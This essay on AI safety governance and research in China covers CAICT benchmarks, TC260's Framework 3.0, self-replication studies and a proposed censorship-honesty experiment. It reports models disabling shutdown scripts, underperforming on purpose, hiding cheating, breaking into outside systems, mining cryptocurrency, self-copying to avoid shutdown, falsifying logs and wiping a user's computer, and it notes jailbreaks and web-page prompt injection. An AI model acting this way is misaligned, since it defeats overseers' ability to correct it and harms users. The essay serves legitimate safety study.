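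### An experiment that could settle the question

A researcher could test the hypothesis directly by training several copies of one uncensored model. Each copy would get the same number of examples, of about the same length, so that the copies differed only in what the examples taught.

| Copy | What its training examples contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary text | The effect of extra training as such |
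| Refusal | Refusals to answer political questions | Whether open withholding spreads |
| Omission | True political answers without the key fact | Whether hidden withholding spreads |
| False assertion | Political answers that contradict what the model knows | Whether dishonesty spreads |
| False trivia | Non-political answers that contradict what the model knows | Whether the politics makes any difference |

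The false answers would have to contradict facts that the original model reliably gets right, or the copy would be learning something new instead of learning to lie. After training, the researcher could check that the copy could still identify its own answers as false by showing them to it, using Casademunt and colleagues' method.

All the copies would then answer questions on unrelated subjects such as chemistry, both in neutral settings and in settings that give them a reason to lie. They would also do programming tasks in which some tests cannot pass and some files are off limits. The researcher would ask each copy whether the tests had passed and whether it had opened the files, then check the answers against the logs, so this part of the experiment would not need another AI system to decide what was true.

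Let h₁ be the share of honest answers from the neutral copy and h₂ the share from a censored one. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

n = 7.84 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

independent questions. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680, and a fall from 90% to 89% takes nearly 15,000. Either is affordable for an automated test. The researcher should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same examples can turn out differently.

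If only the copies trained to assert falsehoods lied about their work, the hypothesis would be right, and refusal would be the safer way to comply with Chinese rules. If the copy trained to refuse also lied, every form of censorship would be suspect. If the copies trained on political falsehoods and false trivia were equally dishonest, the subject of the falsehoods would hardly matter.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that standard training of this kind shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, so it may produce a reflex instead of a strategy of deceiving people. A reflex might well not spread beyond the censored subject. Chinese companies may also train their models for longer and in other ways, and a brief experiment would miss the effects. The researcher could partly deal with this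 by varying the share of censored examples, as Hu and colleagues did with wrong medical advice.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) has a similar design. It trains models on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and then examines them on seven school and college subjects, from biology to philosophy. However, it studies the models' internal activity, and its training questions are not about Chinese politics. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains for honesty instead. It has models answer simple factual questions correctly or falsely and trains them to admit which they did, in the hope that they will also disclose hidden objectives. Its follow-up question, whether the model was telling the truth, would work well in an experiment on censorship training.

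A cheaper approach would be to compare a censored model with a version with the censorship removed. But Casademunt and colleagues cite work showing that such versions often keep some of the old refusals, and removing censorship can change other behaviour too. The Chinese developers are much better placed to test this, because Alibaba or DeepSeek could retrain one of its own models without the political examples and see whether the new version was more honest about its work. A company might want to know that for purely commercial reasons, but publishing the answer would mean describing its censorship training in detail.

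## China's official model tests and its Safety Governance Framework 3.0

A government can find out whether a model misbehaves by asking its developer or by testing the model itself. The best-known official tester in China is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT has tested whether Chinese models invent facts, produce harmful content or write attack code when asked. It has published far less about deception and loss of control, although it added both to its list of tests in February 2026.

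### What CAICT tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version was broad, with headings that included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about AI. A May 2025 update to the benchmark covered only hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. CAICT later reported hallucination rates above 10% for all 15 models.

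In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding corrected his earlier conclusion that the benchmark had shrunk, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Those tests measured how often a model makes mistakes and how easily people can misuse it, but still not whether it might act against its developer's wishes.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, brought that question back. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it has a new section on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Other new sections cover agents and sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The first results, from early 2026, were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, so training a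 model to avoid forbidden words is evidently not enough to make it act safely.

The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0. It was therefore unclear when CAICT would test models for deception and loss of control, or whether it would publish the results.

### Volunteers and unnamed failures

Companies choose whether to take part. For the summer 2026 round, CAICT invited them to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. An industry alliance that works with CAICT helps recruit companies. The tests covered the security of coding models, platforms for developing large models, AI smartphones, automated security testing by agents, and how much programming an AI system can do on its own. The results of this round are unclear.

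Voluntary testing can make a country's models look safer than they are. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious fault, and that developers register 90% of the sound models but only 30% of the faulty ones. CAICT would test 72 sound models and 6 faulty ones, and find a serious fault in 7.7% of those 78 instead of 20%. A certificate would still be informative about the model that received it, but the overall results would not show how common serious faults are among the country's models.

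CAICT also withholds the names of models from most of its published results. It reported, for example, that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. A hospital that uses this model can't tell from the report that the model has a problem. CAICT presumably knows the name, and the industry ministry could ask for it, so in this case the authorities can be better informed than the public.

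CAICT may need to offer anonymity to get companies to volunteer, but it doesn't always withhold names. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it named DeepSeek-R1 and reported that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories", which it called a new type of content security risk. It didn't name the model that had become so easy to manipulate, but two results are too few to show that CAICT has a policy of naming models only over the content of their reasoning.

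### The coding models

CAICT's most revealing published test covered 15 open-source coding models in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

Full results followed in November, as AI Safety in China reported. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to bypass their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. An attacker who kept trying would get working attack code more often, about 70% of the time with three attempts if each were independent.

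This is good evidence that a Chinese state body can find and publish serious faults in the products of leading Chinese companies. Foreign researchers can also repeat the tests because anyone can download open-source models, so the missing names are less of an obstacle. But the main danger in these tests is misuse by people with bad intentions, which a company can admit more easily than disobedience by its own model.

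### Why loss of control ranked below data leaks

The coding results appeared alongside a 58-page CAICT report on AI safety. The report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Loss of control was a medium-to-low priority because CAICT thought it very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority, although CAICT considered them much less severe.

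This ranking weights likelihood more heavily than severity. An expected-harm calculation could easily reverse the order. To use invented numbers, a data leak with a 90% chance and a harm of 1 has an expected harm of 0.9, while loss of control with a 1% chance and a harm of 1,000 has an expected harm of 10 and would rank first. CAICT might reply that nobody can estimate the likelihood or severity of loss of control. It did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

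An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026, only two months after CAICT's report came out. People could still stop the model, so this was not a full loss of control, but it was the kind of smaller incident that might precede one. In the preface to another report, published the same month, CAICT acknowledged that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing was getting harder.

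### Police and intelligence bodies in the working group

In March 2026 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China lists its four vice-chairs, who come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The Evaluation Center runs the database of software flaws that Recorded Future linked to the Ministry of State Security.

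Because of the group's membership, any technical concern raised there immediately reaches the police and people close to the intelligence services. This could help a laboratory warn the government about a dangerous model, but it could also make an engineer from a private company hesitate to describe an embarrassing incident. Both effects may be small, since the group writes standards and has no published role in investigating incidents.

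At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. TC260's list of priorities for 2026 was more practical. It included agent safety, guardrails, data protection and human-like chatbots, but had no separate entry for loss of control. TC260 later published a 90-page study of agents, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The study identifies 11 security threats, mostly everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

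Chinese agencies can warn the public widely when they want to. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by an Austrian developer, spread quickly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning through its database of software flaws on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. These disclosures were fast and useful, but the software was foreign, and no Chinese company or official had to take the blame for it.

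### An association without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It began work in February 2025, on the sidelines of an international summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it also advised the government. It did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

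The association is a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Singer and colleagues find its claim of government support credible, but they could not establish exactly how it relates to the government. They suspect that Beijing backed it mainly to be represented at international meetings. But a speech by Xi Jinping led them to think its members might also be influencing the leadership, and several members sincerely worry about catastrophic risks.

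When something goes wrong, the UK AI Security Institute can search its own test runs. It did so in July 2026 and published its findings within days. The Chinese association runs no tests, so it has no such records. Its members CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have records because they evaluate models, but Singer and colleagues note that the quality of their evaluations is sometimes unclear.

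### The cases in Framework 3.0

The fullest official account of how AI might escape human control is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee prepared under the CAC's guidance and released on 14 September. The first version, in 2024, mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second, in 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle (China Daily, 2025), and the third describes things that models have actually done.

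These descriptions are in a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". TC260 writes that when a user ordered some models to shut down, they altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were being tested and, to get a better evaluation, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others, trying to raise their test scores, exploited weaknesses in their environment and broke into real outside systems. TC260 draws the right technical conclusion that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of the safety tests.

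TC260 names no model, company or country. It attributes the cases to "relevant industry reports", using a Chinese word for reports that usually means news coverage. But the details suggest what it had in mind. The shutdown case closely resembles tests that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025. The case of deliberate underperformance resembles results that Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, had been publishing since 2024.

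| What TC260 describes | Closest public case | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Altering or disabling a shutdown script | Palisade Research's tests of the model o3 | OpenAI |
| Underperforming on purpose in a test | Apollo Research's tests of several models | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Concealing actions to get a better evaluation | Agents that hid their cheating before the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI |
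| Using a flaw in the test environment to enter a real system | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI |
| Using a configuration error to enter a real system | Break-ins during security tests, disclosed in July and August 2026 | Anthropic and Meta |

TC260's wording matches the break-ins especially closely. TC260 mentions both "environment vulnerabilities", the cause at OpenAI, and "configuration defects", the cause at the other two companies. *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (曹, 2026), an article in the official newspaper Guangming Daily, had described the same three companies' disclosures a month before the framework came out.

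None of the cases in the box is recognisably Chinese. Alibaba's ROME agent, the obvious candidate because its misconduct had been public for months, does not seem to fit any of them. It mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's own processors, which could not have raised its test scores, and its developers reported no break-in at another organisation. The sentence just before the box is general enough to include ROME, since it covers models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation. Tencent's agents also tried to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service, but this became public only in October.

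### What Beijing learns from disclosures abroad

Disclosure in open societies evidently informs Chinese officials too. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and a Chinese standards committee described this kind of failure 55 days later. The British institute published its results on 4 August, and Guangming Daily reported the main figures ten days later.

State television was just as direct. 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CCTV, described how OpenAI's agents had deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. It added that this had happened in the United States but raised a question for every country. Two days later the Shanghai news site The Paper published a long list of agents' misdeeds, from deleting a software firm's database to leaking a researcher's access token. All the AI developers it blamed for specific incidents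 were American. The Paper cautioned that some of the break-ins resulted from badly configured tests and were not escapes.

A censored press can easily cover foreign AI failures because they embarrass a rival. Guangming Daily could also mention that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to stop the attack. The coverage still gives Chinese engineers and officials accurate warnings about what agents can do.

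Relying on these warnings carries other risks for China. If American companies become more secretive, Chinese regulators lose one of their best sources. A Chinese model might also have faults that American models don't, perhaps because of how its developer trained it to handle politics. An official who reads only about American accidents may conclude that the problem lies with American companies.

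Officials may know of Chinese cases even though the framework includes none, because they could have received reports through closed channels and kept them out of a public document. Suppose officials had an even chance of knowing about a serious domestic case and would leave it out 90% of the time if they did. The absence of any such case from the framework would then lower the chance that they know of one only from 50% to 47%.

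At least one domestic accident has reached the press. At China's national computer conference in October 2026, the Tsinghua professor Xu Ke described a student who had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. 李 (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, reported the accident in the China Youth Daily without naming the model or its developer. The same article quotes Yu Rui, a researcher at a police ministry institute, who wants every agent to have a traceable identity so that the people or organisations behind it can be held responsible. Traceability would help investigators, but the prospect of liability would also give speakers like Xu a reason not to mention such accidents in public.

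### Recommendations without force of law

Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that Framework 3.0 was not mandatory but that regulators might follow it when they supervise AI products. Ignoring its box on autonomous behaviour breaks no law, but a company has some reason to take the framework seriously, particularly if it expects a recommendation to become a rule.

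Wang Zhiwei, an official from a technical centre of the CAC, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess how well safety guardrails work. Another expert in the same report described a system of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could catch a company that hides a failure, provided the inspectors run their own tests rather than just read the company's.

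The state still depends heavily on researchers and companies to tell it about problems with the most advanced models. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI, said that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Companies are legally required to report incidents, but mostly after harm has occurred. A column in Jewish World Review cites a count by Concordia AI, the organisation behind AI Safety in China, showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

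### What "safety" means in Chinese standards

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official standards use it for political dangers as well as technical ones. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Western researchers have therefore wrongly assumed that Chinese officials who use the word share their concerns. His main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which set out the 2,000-question test that chatbots must pass. The standards list 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first.

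A body that helped draft the standards also helped produce a set of sample questions. These treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, academic research or public art as possible extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. A strict tester could apply the last category to an answer about a dangerous fault in a Chinese AI system, so a model could fail the safety test for warning about the fault.

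A July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group supports Colville. According to HRIC (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, the study found that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements, and that they treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a content security risk. CAICT itself made a similar observation in its November 2025 report, writing that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

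The criticism is therefore right about priorities, at least for the tests that companies have to pass, but it is less convincing as a claim that Chinese concern about technical danger is only a cover for censorship. Colville notes that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 also helped to write the standards. But a company can help to write censorship rules and still worry about losing control of its agents. A disabled shutdown script is not a political matter, and TC260 did not need it to justify censorship. Sheehan and Singer had found both concerns in the second version of the framework. The third version also has both, and lists "illegal information" as a possible result of bad training data a page after the box on autonomous behaviour.

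A second reply is that the work builds skills useful for both purposes. Singer and colleagues report that the association's member institutions test for output that harms China's national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. In either case, testers have to write thousands of questions, find ways round a model's safeguards and score the answers consistently. CAICT's coding tests show that a state body can apply such methods to a danger with no political content. The CAC can also keep a chatbot off the market until it passes, and could one day use that power to enforce tests for deception.

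The skills used in censorship testing transfer less well to testing for loss of control. Censors test only what a model will say, but testers who want to know whether an agent will resist a shutdown have to give it tools and a long task, then read the logs of what it did. A model that recognises either test and behaves well would pass, but only the testers looking for loss of control would have reason to suspect it.

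Reading a model's reasoning, as CAICT and Ant Group did with DeepSeek-R1, could serve both purposes, because a model planning to deceive its testers may write the plan down. But censorship could ruin the method. If DeepSeek responded to the finding by training its models to keep sensitive material out of their reasoning, the models might learn to leave out other things too.

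## Warnings that Chinese researchers publish: self-replication tests and a risk monitor

TC260 described models that disabled shutdown scripts and broke into outside systems, but it did not name them. Chinese researchers usually name the models they test, many of which are Chinese. They have published several studies of self-replication, in which an AI agent makes a working copy of itself. Self-replication matters for loss of control because switching off one copy does not stop the others. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI also runs a public monitor of dangerous capabilities.

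### Fudan University's red line

The first claim to attract wide notice came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two freely downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, could copy themselves without human help. They gave each model the ability to run commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither model refused in any trial.

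OpenAI and Google had found that their own models could not replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues used similar methods but prompted the agent to plan further ahead. They also chose models that anyone can copy in full. A copied agent built on an OpenAI model would still depend on OpenAI's servers, so it would stop if the company switched them off.

The title overstates the result. The agents were obeying an order, and the files they needed were already in their working folder. They did not have to pay for a computer, break into one or avoid being noticed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AISI found that the best models of late 2025 tested fairly well at obtaining money and computing power but much worse at installing themselves on outside machines and keeping access. AISI also warned that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try to replicate on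 its own initiative.

Pan and colleagues also reported that an agent could copy itself to avoid shutdown, but they had added code instructing it to do so when somebody tried to switch it off. The test is a fair warning about what a malicious user could arrange, but it does not show whether the model would try to avoid shutdown without that instruction. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model by mistake while trying to clear a fault.

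In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan team defended its approach by saying that earlier evaluations had tested separate sub-tasks, while its own tested the whole process. This time, 11 of 32 systems succeeded. The defence is reasonable for a test of capability, but these agents, too, were following instructions.

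### Copying without an order

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether AI agents would replicate themselves without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, they ran each agent as an online service on a cluster of servers and gave it the means to manage that service, but never mentioned replication. They tested every model ten times in each of two scenarios.

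In the overload scenario, requests came in faster than the agent could handle them, and its task was to restore normal service. Adding copies of itself was a legitimate solution, and three copies were enough. In the shutdown scenario, an automatic process kept removing the agent's copies to free resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. It could do this by creating a new, separate service that the process would not touch.

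The researchers divided each trial into four stages. The agent had to notice the problem, form the intention to copy itself, produce a working copy, and finally solve the problem. They also recorded how often it made more copies than the task needed, and combined the results in a risk score:

risk = r × (0.5o + 0.5a).

Here r is the share of trials in which the agent copied itself, o is the share in which it made too many copies, and a is its total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the overload scenario, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B copied itself in 80% of trials and made too many copies in 50%, and its total put a close to 1. Its score was therefore about 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.6. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial but never made too many copies, and scored 0.05.

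| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdown: made a copy | Shutdown: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |

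Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the 21 models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That is true if one trial with excessive replication is enough to count, since 14 models had at least one in the overload scenario and 11 in the shutdown scenario. If a model must replicate excessively in at least half of its trials, the numbers fall to 7 and 8. The 21 also count three models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the study tested 18 distinct models.

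The ranking depended heavily on the scenario. Under overload, Alibaba's models looked reckless and Anthropic's looked careful, but in the shutdown scenario Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Qwen scored zero more from incompetence than restraint, because it kept adding copies to the service that was being shut down and never managed to escape, so a more capable successor might do worse.

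Arguably, none of this was misconduct. The agents had permission to add copies, and in the shutdown scenario they had orders to keep the service running. Zhang and colleagues count setting up the separate service as completing the task, so an agent that escaped neatly every time could get a low risk score. The study is better evidence that agents do jobs carelessly than that they want to survive. Careless copying could still damage a poorly protected system. The researchers acknowledge that large companies limit what their agents may do, but many small developers give agents direct control of their servers.

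In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing disobedience, the researchers repeated the overload task with four models but forbade them to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, still copied itself in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but according to their own figures Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials despite the ban.

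The researchers then told the agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. Under this threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, which the researchers describe as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when its survival is at stake. The other three models did not copy themselves more often than before, so this part of the warning is based on one extra trial.

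The evidence that reasoning helps is a little stronger. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B made too many copies in five overload trials instead of seven, and Qwen3-32B in eight instead of ten. Both differences are small but in the same direction. In one example, the reasoning model checked whether its first new copy was working before adding another.

### Concordia's monitor

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to track models over time. Its first report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, Concordia tests a model and gives it one score for capability and another for safety, which covers behavior such as refusing harmful requests. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with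 weak safeguards.

A simplified formula, which is not Concordia's own, shows why the index can rise even when safeguards stay the same. Suppose risk is C × (1 − S), where C is capability and S is safety, each between 0 and 1. A model with C = 0.5 and S = 0.7 has a risk of 0.15. If its successor reaches C = 0.8 with the same safeguards, the risk is 0.24, or 60% higher. The first report found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

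Over the year before that report, the highest risk index on record rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures follow the riskiest model at each date, so they do not show how much more dangerous a typical model became. The loss-of-control assessment included MASK, the honesty test that Hu and colleagues used. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on MASK, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50.

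Concordia, a Beijing organisation, named Chinese companies alongside foreign ones. The cyber, biological and chemical risks of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined. The biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply, as did the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, both American, stayed low on all four risks. Their safeguards were also more reliable than those of any Chinese developer's models, and they were the only families that consistently scored above 80 in a test of 31 ways to get round a model's safeguards.

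Concordia AI's next findings were less reassuring about developers in general. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving, while progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. Companies have more reason to work on misuse because a customer or journalist can easily show that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. China's official testers have also published much more about misuse than about models that disobey instructions.

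Concordia released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase could come from changes to the platform, because different tests can move an index even if the models stay the same. But models' abilities had also improved sharply. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of the year.

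### How free the researchers are

There is no sign that anyone withdrew or restricted this work. The Fudan team published a follow-up three months after its first paper. According to AI Safety in China, a group around Yang Min, one of the original authors and by then a dean at Fudan, reported in 2026 that stronger agents learn to disguise misconduct as legitimate behaviour. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also expanded its testing in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which added a self-replication scenario with limited resources and a study of how agents go wrong as they build up their own memories and tools.

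Chinese researchers also disagree publicly. Fudan announced that models had passed a red line. Seven months later, the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which used a framework written with Concordia, found that no recent model had crossed one. The two teams defined "red line" differently. Even so, a government that wanted a single reassuring message would be unlikely to have let Fudan's claim stand.

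The volume of research has also grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety. Concordia's database later listed more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. One recent paper, with co-authors at the state-owned company China Mobile, found that agents falsified logs and hid errors when they believed they might be shut down.

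Concordia's monitor also reached Chinese readers. AI Safety in China noted that the People's Daily and a newspaper owned by Xinhua both covered it. A failure can be hidden from three audiences: foreign researchers, officials, and the domestic public. This work serves foreign researchers best because most of it is in English, but officials and the domestic public can learn about it without much trouble.

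Researchers have this freedom partly because China's leader, Xi Jinping, has raised the subject himself. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by the American research institute MIRI, reports that Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A scientist who publishes on loss of control is therefore working on an approved problem. Scientists could lose that protection if the leadership changed its mind, or if a finding embarrassed a project that Xi had personally praised.

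The researchers are also close to the state. Fudan is a public university, and the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Concordia is more independent, though it is unclear who pays for the monitor. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* mentions that the organisation held a forum at the state-backed World AI Conference in 2025. Concordia joined TC260's working group in 2026, after publishing its first risk report. Membership gives it a way to bring its findings to regulators, but also a position it could lose.

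Concordia criticises official bodies, but politely. When CAICT published its long report on AI safety in November 2025, Concordia's newsletter called the lack of any discussion of chemical, biological and nuclear risks "surprising". Legal scholars can be blunter. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in an academic journal that China's AI rules suffer from weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority. His main remedy was a comprehensive AI law. He also wanted the central government to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects, which is a politically safe recommendation in China. AI Safety in China reported that a group including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek had urged Chinese developers, in *Science*, to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety.

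China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. The subjects that Chinese researchers choose offer some support for this. The four dangers in Concordia's monitor don't involve domestic politics, and none of these studies examines whether censorship makes models less safe or accuses a named company of hiding an accident. They report how a product behaves in a test, and it is much easier to say that about a powerful company than to accuse its managers of concealment.

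### What the developers publish

Chinese companies publish less about their own models than outside researchers do. Concordia, which released its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China in July, found safety results from only half of the ten developers it counted. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June.

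| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a whistleblowing policy or a full safety framework, a document in which a developer commits to particular tests and to precautions if a model fails them. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The experts credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They harshly criticized the companies' willingness to leave the most extreme risks to government guidance, calling it "complete passivity".

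Political systems explain only part of these differences. Mistral is French and came last, and xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies despite being subject to the American press and courts. The three leaders are all American, so openness may allow good disclosure without making it likely. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

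The grades also measure what outsiders can see, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but reported only to a ministry would still get an F for risk assessment. A little openness may not help much either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risks, but the company's grade for risk assessment in the summer of 2026 was an F.

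Chinese practice may be changing. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. All of this came too late to be included in the summer index.

### What a released model cannot reveal

Concordia and the Shanghai researchers test finished models. A developer may have seen an earlier version misbehave, trained the behavior out of it and released the model without mentioning the problem. Outsiders can't examine the earlier version or its logs. Nobody could have discovered the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining by downloading ROME and asking it questions.

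Companies also use models internally before they release them, often with access to code and servers that no outside tester would get. An accident can depend on that access as much as on the model. According to Last Week in AI (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot reached the live internet that summer during an evaluation that was supposed to contain it, and American models had done the same. Running the model on another computer would not reproduce the gap in the test environment that allowed this.

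Outside tests can also miss rare failures. Anthropic's first search of its records found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If an outsider could recreate the same conditions, ten trials, the number Zhang and colleagues ran in each scenario, would have roughly a 1 in 4,700 chance of producing a break-in. Even 10,000 trials would have only a 19% chance. The developer can search records of ordinary work it has already paid for, whereas an outsider has to pay for every run.

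AI companies have occasionally given outsiders internal access. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the American evaluator METR, examines the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. No Chinese developer took part. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory probably have the skills to do a similar study in China, but Alibaba or DeepSeek would first have to open its records to them.
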